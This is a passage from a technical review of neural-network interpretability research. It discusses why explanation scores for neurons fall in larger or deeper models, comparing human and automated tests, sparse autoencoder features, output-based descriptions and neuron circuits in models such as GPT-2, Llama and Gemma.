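ResNet-50 scored higher in the original test, but people gained more from the informative images with ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the two models reverses, but this depends on how one corrects for the baseline. People gained 23 of the 40 points available above the baseline with ResNet-50, and 27 of about 46 with ViT-B/32. As a share of the possible gain, that is 57 or 58 per cent for both, so the two models look about equal. The correction weakens the evidence that newer models are harder to understand, but it does not show that scale helps.

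### Replacing the human judge

Running the test with people for every unit of a large model would be far too expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the people in the test with a program that uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look that its developers had fitted to human judgments.

Call the exciting test image q⁺ and the suppressing one q⁻, and the two sets of example images E⁺ and E⁻. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test image and a set of examples. The probability that the program chooses correctly is

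p = σ(α × [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

where σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5, and α sets how confident the program is. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the exciting examples and 0.3 to the suppressing ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The expression in square brackets is then 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. With α at 5, an arbitrary value for this example, p is 0.88. A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tests.

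The researchers set α using 5 per cent of the units that people had already judged. Across all those units, the program's scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores. A perfect program would reach only about 0.82, because each human score is based on about 30 answers and is therefore noisy.

Averages for whole models agreed even better, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation covers 14 conditions because two of the models appear at several levels of difficulty, so some of the agreement probably reflects large differences between easy and hard tests rather than small differences between models.

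The researchers also made predictions about units that nobody had judged yet. They selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50, then tested them on 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with random units in between. The correlation on the new data was 0.85.

This is good evidence that the program predicts how people will do on the test, but weaker evidence that people understand the units, because the formula also uses the suppressing images and the program can eliminate answers just as people can.

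### Accuracy and interpretability in 835 models

Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Having people score them would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest.

More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the average score. Accuracy is also not the same as size, because more accurate models are often larger but may also be newer, with different designs and training data. Units in LayerNorm layers, which some newer designs use, also scored lower than units in the BatchNorm layers of older designs.

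The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, and models differed mostly in their worst units. In the models with the widest range of scores, one group of units scored only slightly above 0.5, which suggests the example images barely helped. A model's average can therefore fall because a minority of its units become hard to understand. This could also be happening in the Llama layers where explanation scores have two peaks.

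The researchers then followed one ResNet-50 through 100 rounds of training on ImageNet. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because its units responded to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first round and then fell as the model became more accurate.

The number of units stayed the same throughout, so the model's size cannot explain this decline. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Example images from units whose scores fell sharply fit this idea, which supports the explanation that more capable models have more abstract features. However, scores could also fall because a network stores more features in superposition as it learns. The experiment followed only one model.

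### Depth and width

On average, scores fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose over most of the rest and fell again in the last tenth. Explanation scores in Llama-3.1-8B also fell and then recovered, but their low point came later, about a third of the way through the layers.

Units in wider layers tended to score higher, as one would expect if superposition makes units hard to understand. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports the strongest correlation, 0.97, for linear layers, the kind that make up an MLP. However, each correlation comes from just five averages, and the widths are relative to other layers in the same model. Convolutional networks usually have wider layers towards the end, where scores are higher anyway, so depth may explain part of the correlation.

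### A newer test with pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues also designed two tests that people can't pass by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, people click where they think a feature will appear in a new image. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. The researchers used sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

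Of the six vision transformers in the study, only ViT-S and ViT-B differ in size but had the same kind of training. People scored 80 at pointing for ViT-S and 86 for the larger ViT-B, where 50 is chance. Their descriptions fitted the images about equally well for both models. However, the autoencoder for ViT-B had twice as many features, which could explain the difference in pointing scores, as in Heap and colleagues' study of Pythia.

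Four newer models about the size of ViT-B, trained for general use, all scored lower than ViT-B on both tests. Features active in a small part of the image were easier to understand, and the newer models' features tended to be more spread out. How a model was trained therefore seems to affect its interpretability, even among models of similar size.

This study found no significant correlation between interpretability and accuracy. But the correlation between accuracy and the pointing score was −0.48, close to the −0.5 found earlier across 835 models. With only six models, a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance, so the study is not good evidence against the earlier finding.

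### What carries over to language models

The picture test avoids the weaknesses of written explanations, but it misses some of the difficulty that lowers explanation scores in language models. People can match two pictures that look alike without knowing what they have in common. A neuron that responds to spelling mistakes earlier in a text would be much harder to recognise from nine passages, because the passages could be about anything. If larger language models have more such neurons, their scores could fall even if people found the units of larger image models as easy to recognise as those of smaller ones.

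Polysemantic units can also score well on this test. Suppose a unit responds to both cars and cats, and both appear among its nine exciting images. If the new exciting image shows a cat, a participant can correctly match it to the cats. The picture test could therefore give similar scores to a small model with monosemantic units and a large one with polysemantic units, as long as the examples showed all the meanings. Like top-and-random scores, it also provides little information about weaker activations.

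The 2023 study is also limited in the range of model sizes it covers. Its largest model has 89 million parameters, fewer than GPT-2 Small, so the human results cover little or none of the size range used in most comparisons of language models. The researchers thought larger models were unlikely to change the results much, but they did not test any.

The 2023 study found that scale did not improve interpretability, which is a weaker claim than saying scale made it worse. The human scores could reflect no effect or a small decline, whereas OpenAI reported that explanation scores fell steeply with model size. An unchanged average could also result from opposite trends within a model, like those Dravid and colleagues found for Rosetta Neurons and other neurons in vision models.

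## Abstract and output-related neurons in later layers

A neuron can respond to a single property of the text and still get a low explanation score. Bills and colleagues wrote in 2023 that some neurons might represent concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. If later layers and larger models have more of these neurons, scores could fall without any increase in superposition.

### How one meaning can score as badly as twenty

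According to the abstraction hypothesis, many low-scoring neurons have one meaning that a short description misses. The meaning may depend on text far back in the passage, such as a spelling mistake. It may have no short name. Or it may concern the next token, which the neuron helps predict, and have little to do with the token on which the neuron fires.

Suppose a neuron fires only on numbers that break a pattern, and one number in 20 does so. GPT-4 describes it as responding to "numbers". This description has a recall of 1, because the neuron fires on nothing else, but a precision of only 0.05. For a neuron that fires rarely and always with the same strength, the highest possible score is roughly

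r ≈ √(precision × recall)

which gives √0.05, or 0.22. A polysemantic neuron with 20 equally strong meanings would have the same limit if its description named one of them, but with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05. The score alone cannot distinguish the two neurons, but other tests could.

| Test | One meaning that the description misses | Several unrelated meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Better description of a single property | Restores the score | Leaves it at about 1/√m or lower, for m equal meanings |
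| Longer excerpts | Raise the score if the meaning depends on distant text | Make little difference |
| Tokens that the neuron promotes | Form one group if the meaning concerns the next token | Form several unrelated groups |
| Inputs that the description misses | Are related to the ones it covers | Form concepts of their own |
| Features from a dictionary method | Still score worse in later layers | Score about equally at every depth, if the method separates the meanings |

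A longer description could raise a polysemantic neuron's score simply by listing more of its meanings. A higher score from a longer description therefore supports the abstraction hypothesis only if the extra words define a single property more precisely.

### The neurons that OpenAI's researchers found by hand

Besides the neuron for broken patterns, Bills and colleagues found neurons for similes. These neurons are hard to describe by particular words, because similes such as "as white as snow" and "fought like a lion" can have no words in common. Many similes contain "as" or "like", but these words mostly occur in other constructions, so a description that named only them would have low precision.

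The "don't stop" neuron is a milder case. If a description of it is too broad, the fix is to describe one property more exactly, as the abstraction hypothesis predicts. But the researchers were looking for interesting neurons, so these examples don't show that such neurons were more common in later layers or larger models.

OpenAI also gave an example of an explanation that could score well without describing what the neuron does. A neuron that fires on full stops might be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or counting sentences. The explanation "full stops" would predict its activations equally well in both cases. Output-related neurons therefore lower the average score only if their effect on the next token also makes their activations hard to predict from the text.

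One neuron fires where "from" is likely to come next. Bills and colleagues also experimented with explanations based on the next token, which suit this kind of neuron better. But even a correct explanation is hard to apply. In OpenAI's simulation prompt, GPT-4 has to predict each token's activation before it sees the next token, so it has to guess whether "from" will follow. The neuron's activations depend on the subject model's own predictions, which may differ from GPT-4's.

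### What short excerpts leave out

An explainer that receives only a short excerpt of a long text may not see what caused the subject model's neuron to activate. One of Neuronpedia's explanation types shows the explainer 24 tokens around the neuron's highest activation. If the neuron were responding to a spelling mistake 100 tokens earlier, the excerpt would not include it, and the explainer would have to find a pattern in passages that might have nothing else in common.

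If the subject model processes only a short passage, its neurons cannot respond to earlier text from the same document. Transluce used passages of up to 95 tokens both to write and to score its descriptions of Llama's neurons. A description could score well on those passages but fail on a long document, where the neuron may behave differently.

OpenAI published a list of neurons that are sensitive to truncation, which Ecosyste.ms lists by title. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how much context a neuron needs. They took 20 top-activating texts of 1,024 tokens each and found the token in each that activated the neuron most. They then fed the model that token alone and added the earlier tokens back one at a time, from right to left, until the activation reached half its original value. A neuron that responds to a particular word needs no earlier tokens, while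 one that responds to a subject or style may need many.

In the small subject model, which had six layers of 3,072 neurons each, neurons in later layers tended to need longer context and to respond to more abstract concepts. The model used SoLU, an activation function designed to reduce polysemanticity by discouraging many neurons in a layer from firing at once. SoLU makes monosemantic neurons more common but does not eliminate polysemantic ones.

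This is consistent with word form having less influence in later layers. Context-dependent neurons don't require a large model, though. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identified neurons in GPT-2 Small, the smallest model of its series, that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text.

### Dictionary features in BERT

SASC scores for BERT fall with depth, even though they concern dictionary features instead of neurons. This suggests that polysemantic neurons are not the only cause of lower scores in later layers. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) scored 1,500 of these features, called transformer factors, across 13 layers in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*.

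For each factor, SASC finds the three-word sequences that produce the strongest responses. GPT-3 receives 30 sequences drawn at random from the top 50 and writes five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, it then writes ten sentences that fit the description and ten that don't. The score is

(average response to fitting sentences − average response to other sentences) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the factor's responses to ordinary text. The average over all layers was 1.77.

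The formula gives a second reason to doubt that polysemanticity caused the decline. If a factor responds equally to cooking and football, the description "cooking" can still get a high score, because the sentences about cooking activate the factor. A correlation score would be lower, because the description doesn't predict the factor's response to football sentences. Mixed meanings could still lower the SASC score indirectly, by leading GPT-3 to write a vague description that covers both topics.

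However, the score also depends on how often a factor responds. For factors that always respond with the same strength, a perfect description would score about 10 if the factor responds to 1 per cent of the text and 2.5 if it responds to 20 per cent. Later factors could therefore score lower because they respond more often, even if GPT-3 described them just as well.

Singh and colleagues got similar results with sequences of two or four words, but only on their artificial detectors, which responded to subjects that a short phrase can convey. The short sequences may still lower the scores of later factors. That would support the idea that later features are more abstract, but it would also mean a better method could raise their scores.

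A comparison with 31 descriptions that people wrote in earlier work suggests that SASC overlooked some structural patterns. People called one factor a "repetitive structure detector", while SASC described it as responding to "versions or translations". People described another as responding to unit conversions in parentheses, while SASC described it as responding to "names of places, people, or things". SASC's descriptions scored higher on average (1.6 against 1.0), but the human descriptions could have scored lower even where they were right, because it may be harder for GPT-3 to write suitable test sentences for a structure than for a topic.

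The difficulty also appears beyond BERT. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) reports that many of the sparse features extracted from GPT-4 were hard to interpret and activated with no clear pattern. Some features were therefore hard to describe even after an attempt to separate the neurons' meanings, though imperfect separation could also explain this.

### Describing a neuron by the tokens it promotes

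A neuron's effect on the output can be easier to interpret than its input. Multiplying its output weights by the language model head's vector for a token shows how much the neuron directly promotes or suppresses that token. For example, suppose a model has two dimensions, a neuron has output weights of (2, 0), and the vectors for "from", "to" and "cat" are (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The products are 2, −2 and 0, so the neuron promotes "from", suppresses "to" and has no direct effect on "cat".

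Gurnee and colleagues studied GPT-2 models with different random starting weights and found many late-layer neurons that each promote or suppress a coherent set of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. One neuron makes the model less likely to predict whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are often years. A few others mainly change how certain the model is about the next token. Each of these has a single function, but neither its excerpts nor a list of the tokens it promotes would necessarily reveal that function.

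Several tools now give the explainer information about a neuron's output. EleutherAI's 2024 experiments included a prompt instructing the explainer to list the tokens a neuron promotes. In May 2025, Neuronpedia modified OpenAI's method to show the explainer the tokens a neuron promotes most.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested how much this information helps. They compared three kinds of evidence:

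- the passages that activate a neuron most
- the 50 tokens that its output weights most promote and the 50 they most suppress
- the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers force the neuron to a high activation on 32 random prompts.

GPT-4o-mini turned each kind of evidence into a description. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. A description passed if the first five activated it more on average, so a useless description should pass about half the time. The table gives the results for 2,560 neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, 80 from each layer.

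| Basis of the description | Descriptions that passed |
|---|---|
| Top-activating passages | 85.6% |
| Top-activating passages, with Transluce's selection of the best candidate | 89.8% |
| Tokens promoted or suppressed by the output weights | 71.2% |
| Tokens affected by forcing the neuron | 74.0% |
| All three kinds of evidence | 86.2% |

Adding the output evidence to the passages barely changed the results of the input test. If GPT-4 had scored badly mainly because it did not account for how neurons affect the next token, one would expect a clearer gain. But the test is coarse, since a description such as "numbers" would pass for the broken-pattern neuron if a single generated sentence happened to contain a broken pattern. The averages over all layers could also hide a gain in the last few.

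In the output test, the researchers forced a feature or neuron to high activations while the model continued prompts such as "I think". A judge then used the description to pick out the resulting texts from three sets, the other two of which came from amplifying other features. Descriptions based on output generally did better than those based on passages. The ones based on output weights also improved in later layers, which fits the idea that later layers are closer to the prediction. However, for features and neurons in MLP layers, the judge chose correctly only about 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

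Input and output descriptions can complement each other. One feature in the study fires mainly on text about business and competition and promotes words related to war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B. The output description was similar to the input description for 41 features, more general for 23 and complementary for another 23. The two had no clear relation for the remaining 13.

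In those 23 cases, the top-activating passages led to too narrow a description, which is one form of the mistake that the abstraction hypothesis predicts. But the sample contained no neurons, only features whose descriptions had passed both tests. Output descriptions also work only for properties that tokens can express, so they would be of little use for a neuron that responds to a position in the text.

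### Splitting a neuron's weights

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), by Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, looks for several groups of tokens in one neuron. The method, ROTATE, searches for directions that are close to the neuron's weight vector w but strongly affect only a few tokens. It finds each direction v by minimising

−λ·log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The kurtosis is high when v promotes or suppresses a few tokens much more than the rest, and cos(v, w) is 1 when v and w point the same way. λ sets the balance between high kurtosis and alignment with w. ROTATE then excludes the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. The researchers call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

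They tested 100 neurons in each of four layers. For the first measure in the table, a language model wrote 40 texts that fitted a channel's description and 40 that didn't, and the channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more on the fitting texts. For the second, a judge saw a text that activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five options.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
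|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels that passed | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Same test, best result with autoencoder features | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Texts matched to the right channel (chance: 20%) | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |

The researchers also removed channels from the neuron's weights. Removing the channel that best matched an input reduced the neuron's activation on that input almost to zero, while removing a different channel left it nearly unchanged. Different inputs therefore activate the neuron through different parts of its weights, as one would expect if the neuron had several meanings.

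However, a neuron with one broad meaning could produce similar results. ROTATE excludes the tokens it has already found, so words for a single concept could end up in several channels. The number of channels, 50, is a setting of the method and doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has. In the matching test, the four wrong descriptions came from other neurons, so the judge never had to distinguish two channels of the same neuron.

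The researchers combined ROTATE's channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons and compared these with Transluce's on 150 Llama neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22. On texts ranked roughly 100th to 500th by activation, the judge preferred ROTATE's descriptions 63 to 69 per cent of the time. But it only judged texts on which the neuron fired, so the comparison did not penalise descriptions that were too broad. The result is good evidence that descriptions based on top-activating passages leave things out, but the omissions could be further meanings or a more general version of the same meaning.

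### When "abstract" means "unexplained"

The abstraction hypothesis is hard to refute if every neuron without a good description counts as abstract. A neuron for a concept that has no name would score badly with any description, but so would a neuron with 50 unrelated meanings. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires a measure of abstractness that does not depend on the explanation score.

One such measure is how much context a neuron depends on. Another is whether the neuron recurs in independently trained models. A recurring neuron that nobody can describe would be a good candidate for a nameless concept. In GPT-2, though, the neurons that recurred usually had a clear interpretation. This suggests that nameless concepts are uncommon among recurring neurons in small models, but it doesn't show how common they are in large ones.

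*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that the inputs GPT-4's best descriptions missed usually formed a concept unrelated to the description, which suggests that the neurons have several meanings rather than one abstract meaning. But the study covered only neurons with scores of at least 0.8, and most of the best-explained neurons in GPT-2 XL are in the first few layers. Repeating the analysis on low-scoring neurons in later layers would test the abstraction hypothesis much better.

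Depth is also an imperfect measure of abstraction. Explanation scores in Llama-3.1-8B rise again after layer 11, so either its neurons do not keep getting more abstract or abstraction does not always make them harder to describe. Neurons can also be specialised without being abstract. The shared neurons in larger Pythia models respond more to code and mathematics, but a specialised concept such as "JavaScript" is easy to name.

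The evidence for more abstract neurons comes mostly from comparing layers within a model, whereas the 2023 decline in scores also appeared between models. To test whether abstraction explains that decline, researchers could sample neurons from several sizes of one model family and describe each neuron twice, once from short excerpts and once from long excerpts with the promoted tokens added. Each description would have to name a single property. If the second set closed much of the gap in scores between small and large models, abstraction would be a likely cause. If the gap remained, the neurons might have several meanings or a single one that the explainer still missed, and only the first possibility would be evidence for superposition.

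## Sparse features, neuron circuits and sparser architectures

A comparison between small and large models can't easily separate the effects of superposition, abstraction and weaknesses in the method, because all three may change with size. Researchers can instead keep the model the same and explain something other than its neurons. If the same explainer and simulator then produce much higher scores, their limits cannot be the whole reason that neurons score badly. Researchers can also change the architecture so that a network is less likely to mix several features in one neuron.

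### Searching for explainable directions

Bills and colleagues tried the first approach in 2023. Leo Gao had the idea of searching for directions that GPT-4 could explain well. A direction is a weighted mixture of a layer's neurons, and its activation on a token is

d = v₁m₁ + v₂m₂ + …

where the m are the neurons' activations and the v are the weights. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

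The search starts from random weights. GPT-4 describes the resulting direction and simulates its activations from the description, just as it would for a neuron. The procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the correlation between these simulated activations and the direction's real ones. With the simulated activations held constant, the correlation changes smoothly with the weights, so the procedure can follow its gradient. GPT-4 then describes the new direction, and the cycle repeats.

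Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron A fires on French and on code, and neuron B fires only on code. GPT-4 describes A as responding to French text.

| | French token | Code token | Other token | Other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "French text" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direction A − B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The description scores 0.58 for neuron A and 1 for the direction A − B, because subtracting B removes the response to code.

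Atkinson and Feucht report that the directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The subject model, explainer and simulator were the same in both cases. GPT-4 could therefore describe and simulate some properties of layer 10 quite well, so the neurons' low scores were not entirely due to a poor explainer or simulator.

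But the procedure chooses directions that score well, which can inflate their scores. With the simulated activations held constant, finding the best weights amounts to a linear regression that predicts those activations from the neurons' real activations. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, so the regression has 6,400 weights. On 6,400 tokens or fewer, it could usually match any simulated activations perfectly, even ones from a meaningless description. On 64,000 tokens, a meaningless description could still reach a correlation of about √(6,400/64,000), or 0.32. Scoring the finished direction on new text would remove this advantage, but Atkinson and Feucht don't say which text they used for the final scores.

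The directions found by the search have a second advantage, which testing them on new text would not remove. If GPT-4 describes a random direction as "commas", the next step moves the direction towards commas, and the following description is likely to mention them again. The search can therefore settle on whatever is easy to describe and simulate, even if the rest of the network makes little use of it. Several searches could also settle on the same property. The directions found could therefore average 0.718 even if most of the information in the layer is hard to describe.

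### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder finds directions by training to reconstruct the model's activations from a few features at a time. This training uses no descriptions, so the explainer has no influence on which features it finds.

The network has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

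z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x′ = Dz + c

E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total feature activation, and λ sets its strength.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). When both neurons activate at 0.7, the decoder can rebuild the vector exactly from the first two features at 0.7 each or from the third at 1. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.14 for the two features and 0.10 for the single one, so training favours the single feature. Instead of using a penalty, some autoencoders keep only the k largest feature activations and set the rest to zero.

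The autoencoder can have more features than the vector has dimensions, so it could in principle list all five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions. The autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B had about 16,000 or 131,000 features, and a few dozen were typically active on a given token.

The reconstruction is never perfect. Arora and colleagues point out that this leaves an error term with no interpretation, and that the features can themselves be polysemantic. One cause of this polysemanticity is absorption, where a general feature fails to fire on some inputs it should fire on because a more specific feature fires instead.

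### Features and neurons with the same explainer

Paulo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that autoencoder features are interpretable and potentially more monosemantic than neurons. They also compared features with neurons in two larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature or neuron and judged the descriptions using fuzzing and detection, two tests on which guessing scores about 0.5.

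To make the neurons sparser, the researchers counted a neuron as active on a token only if its activation was among the 32 or 256 highest for that token. The table gives median scores.

| | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B** | | |
| Autoencoder, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Autoencoder, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Neurons, top 32 per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Neurons, top 256 per token | 0.59 | 0.57 |
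| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | |
| Autoencoder, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Autoencoder on MLP outputs, 262,000 features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Neurons, top 32 per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Neurons, top 256 per token | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| **Baselines** | | |
| Untrained autoencoder with random directions | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Features scored much higher than neurons in both models. Llama's neurons scored no higher than the random directions, but the researchers appear to have measured the random directions in Gemma.

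The gap between feature and neuron scores is larger in Llama, whose features score higher than Gemma's but whose neurons score lower. Low neuron scores therefore do not mean that a model's features are hard to describe. However, Llama's higher feature scores may come from differences in the size and training of the two models' autoencoders rather than from the model itself.

Rarity can't account for most of the gap between feature and neuron scores in Gemma. A unit that fires on less of the text has a narrower role and should be easier to describe, which could favour features in the larger autoencoder. But features in the smaller autoencoder are about as rare as neurons and still score 0.11 higher on both tests. That autoencoder has 16,384 features, with about 35 to 50 active at a time, so an average feature is active on roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of tokens. A layer of Gemma 2 9B has 14,336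 neurons, so an average neuron is active on about 0.2 per cent under the top-32 rule.

This is some of the better evidence that neurons are a poor unit for describing these models, as superposition would predict. It is weaker evidence about why scores fall with size. Superposition could explain the 2023 decline if the gap between features and neurons widened in larger models, but Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are too close in size to test this. Autoencoders can also get high scores on transformers with random weights, so a high feature score alone does not show that the autoencoder has recovered something the model learned.

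If the abstraction hypothesis were right and later features were more abstract, their descriptions should score worse even after an autoencoder had separated them. But in Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that features in the earliest layers scored lowest and that scores stayed about constant after the first few layers. This differs from the decline in BERT. However, they gave the explainer excerpts of only 32 tokens and expected it to miss features that depend on longer context. Detection and fuzzing can also be too easy, since random excerpts that don't activate a feature are usually about something else.

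Simulation is harder than fuzzing. The description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", for one feature in Gemma 2 9B, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to work out which parts of each web address activated the feature. For 100 features, the median simulation score was 0.29 with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and simulator, and 0.36 when a person wrote the descriptions.

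Arora and colleagues take their neuron descriptions from Transluce, whose descriptions of Llama's neurons scored 0.38 on average with a simulator of the same size. Comparing this with the feature scores from Paulo and colleagues shows that descriptions can still be quite inaccurate after features are separated. Neurons aren't necessarily easier to simulate than features, though, because Transluce tested on strongly activating and random excerpts, while Paulo and colleagues included the whole range of activation.

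### Circuits made of neurons

An explanation score evaluates one neuron at a time. To learn how a model produces a particular answer, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units that can produce the answer without the rest of the model. Arora and colleagues found that a circuit made of neurons does not have to be much larger than one made of autoencoder features. The neuron circuit should have to be much larger if each concept were spread over a great many neurons.

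Their main test was subject-verb agreement. The model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with a plural verb such as "have", even though another noun comes between the subject and the verb. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers selected a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 other pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.

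They measured the model's preference for the correct verb as a difference in logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. To test a circuit, they fixed everything outside it at its mean activation. The circuit's faithfulness is

(preference with only the circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference with the full model − preference with nothing)

where "nothing" means that all the units are fixed at their means. Suppose the preference is 4 with the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.6 with only the circuit. The faithfulness is then 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the circuit and leaves everything else running. If the preference falls to 0.4, completeness is 0.1. Despite the name, lower is better, because it means that little outside the circuit could do the same job.

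In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both measures. The paper's summary says roughly 100 are needed to control the behaviour. Both numbers are less than 0.05 per cent of the model's 458,752 neurons, although the count treats the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units. Circuits made of features from an autoencoder on the MLP outputs were about the same size.

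### Two changes that closed the gap

Arora and colleagues found that earlier circuit studies had rated neurons much worse than autoencoder features in large part because they compared the features with the wrong coordinates. Those studies used the MLP's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons' activations. A single active neuron can change almost every coordinate of that output, so reproducing its effect may take many coordinates. Using the activations before the matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

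They also changed how they estimated each unit's contribution. The earlier method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on the singular sentence to its value on the plural one. It measures how strongly the answer depends on the unit at each step, then multiplies the average by the total change in activation. In this study it needed ten backward passes through the model, and its results can be noisy in deep networks.

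The replacement, RelP, needs one backward pass. It treats some quantities that normally vary, such as the attention pattern, as constants, which makes most of the model linear for assigning credit. A gated neuron is still a product of two factors, so it needs a correction. If the factors are 2 and 3, the neuron's activation is 6, but multiplying each factor by the activation's gradient with respect to it gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12. RelP halves these contributions so that they add up to 6.

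RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and features from the MLP outputs. The researchers used RelP's simplified model only to choose the neurons and ran all final tests on the original model. The neurons also did well when the researchers selected them using single sentences instead of matched pairs. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neuron circuits were again far smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates and competitive with circuits of autoencoder features.

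### Why a small circuit can have badly described neurons

Finding a small circuit shows that a few neurons matter for a task, but not that a short description can predict when they fire. Suppose a neuron responds to both plural nouns and chess openings. It could work well in the agreement circuit on sentences about secretaries and cars, where chess openings never come up, but its description would still score badly on ordinary text.

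A neuron may also have one coherent role that its description misses. Arora and colleagues examined the neurons in a 500-unit circuit that processes sentences like the one about the secretaries, and compared their reading of the neurons' top-activating excerpts with Transluce's automatic descriptions.

| Neuron | Start of the automatic description | The researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, neuron 4140, positive | Words indicating qualities or categories | Plural nouns in several languages |
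| Layer 19, neuron 12056, negative | Direct references to objects or concepts | Plural subjects in English, such as "they" |
| Layer 30, neuron 13476, positive | Specific names of scholars | The end of a joint noun phrase, such as "Chen and Sandino" |

The third example is especially clear. Many of the passages may well have contained scholars' names, but the verb is plural because "and" joins two names. As the abstraction hypothesis predicts, the neuron has a coherent grammatical role that a description based on subject matter misses. A better explainer might have found that role, so the examples also support the idea that weaknesses in the method lower the scores.

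However, the researchers knew that the neurons belonged to an agreement circuit, which could have led them to see grammar in the excerpts. They reported their own interpretations only for the neurons they considered most important, and gave no explanation scores for those interpretations. A fair test would use a simulator to score both descriptions on new text.

The paper also gives evidence that single neurons can matter in a fairly large model. Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing the activation of just one neuron in layer 23, which fires on "is" in statements about state capitals, made the model name the state instead of the capital in more than half of the questions. In GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues had found no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect. But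 they chose neurons by their descriptions or the tokens that activated them, whereas Arora and colleagues chose this one because it contributed strongly to the answer.

Their method found 257 important neurons for the question about Dallas. The researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Changing the activations of five of these groups changed the model's top answer. This explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons. The researchers concede that their circuits still contain too many neurons for people to understand easily.

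In the agreement task, a circuit drawn from up to 1,000 neurons needed about 100,000 connections among them to reach 80 per cent faithfulness. A model can therefore use few neurons for a simple task and still follow an algorithm that is hard to understand.

Arora and colleagues suggest that newer architectures may favour sparse neuron activity. Gated MLPs, which Llama uses, may hold more features without making their activations less sparse. If so, a decline in GPT-2 may not continue in newer model families. This effect of gating is still a guess, because the study did not compare models that differed only in whether they had gates.

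### Activation functions that discourage sharing

Bai and Ma note that autoencoders add noise when they reconstruct activations, and ask whether researchers could build sparsity into the language model instead. Some earlier attempts changed the model's activation function.

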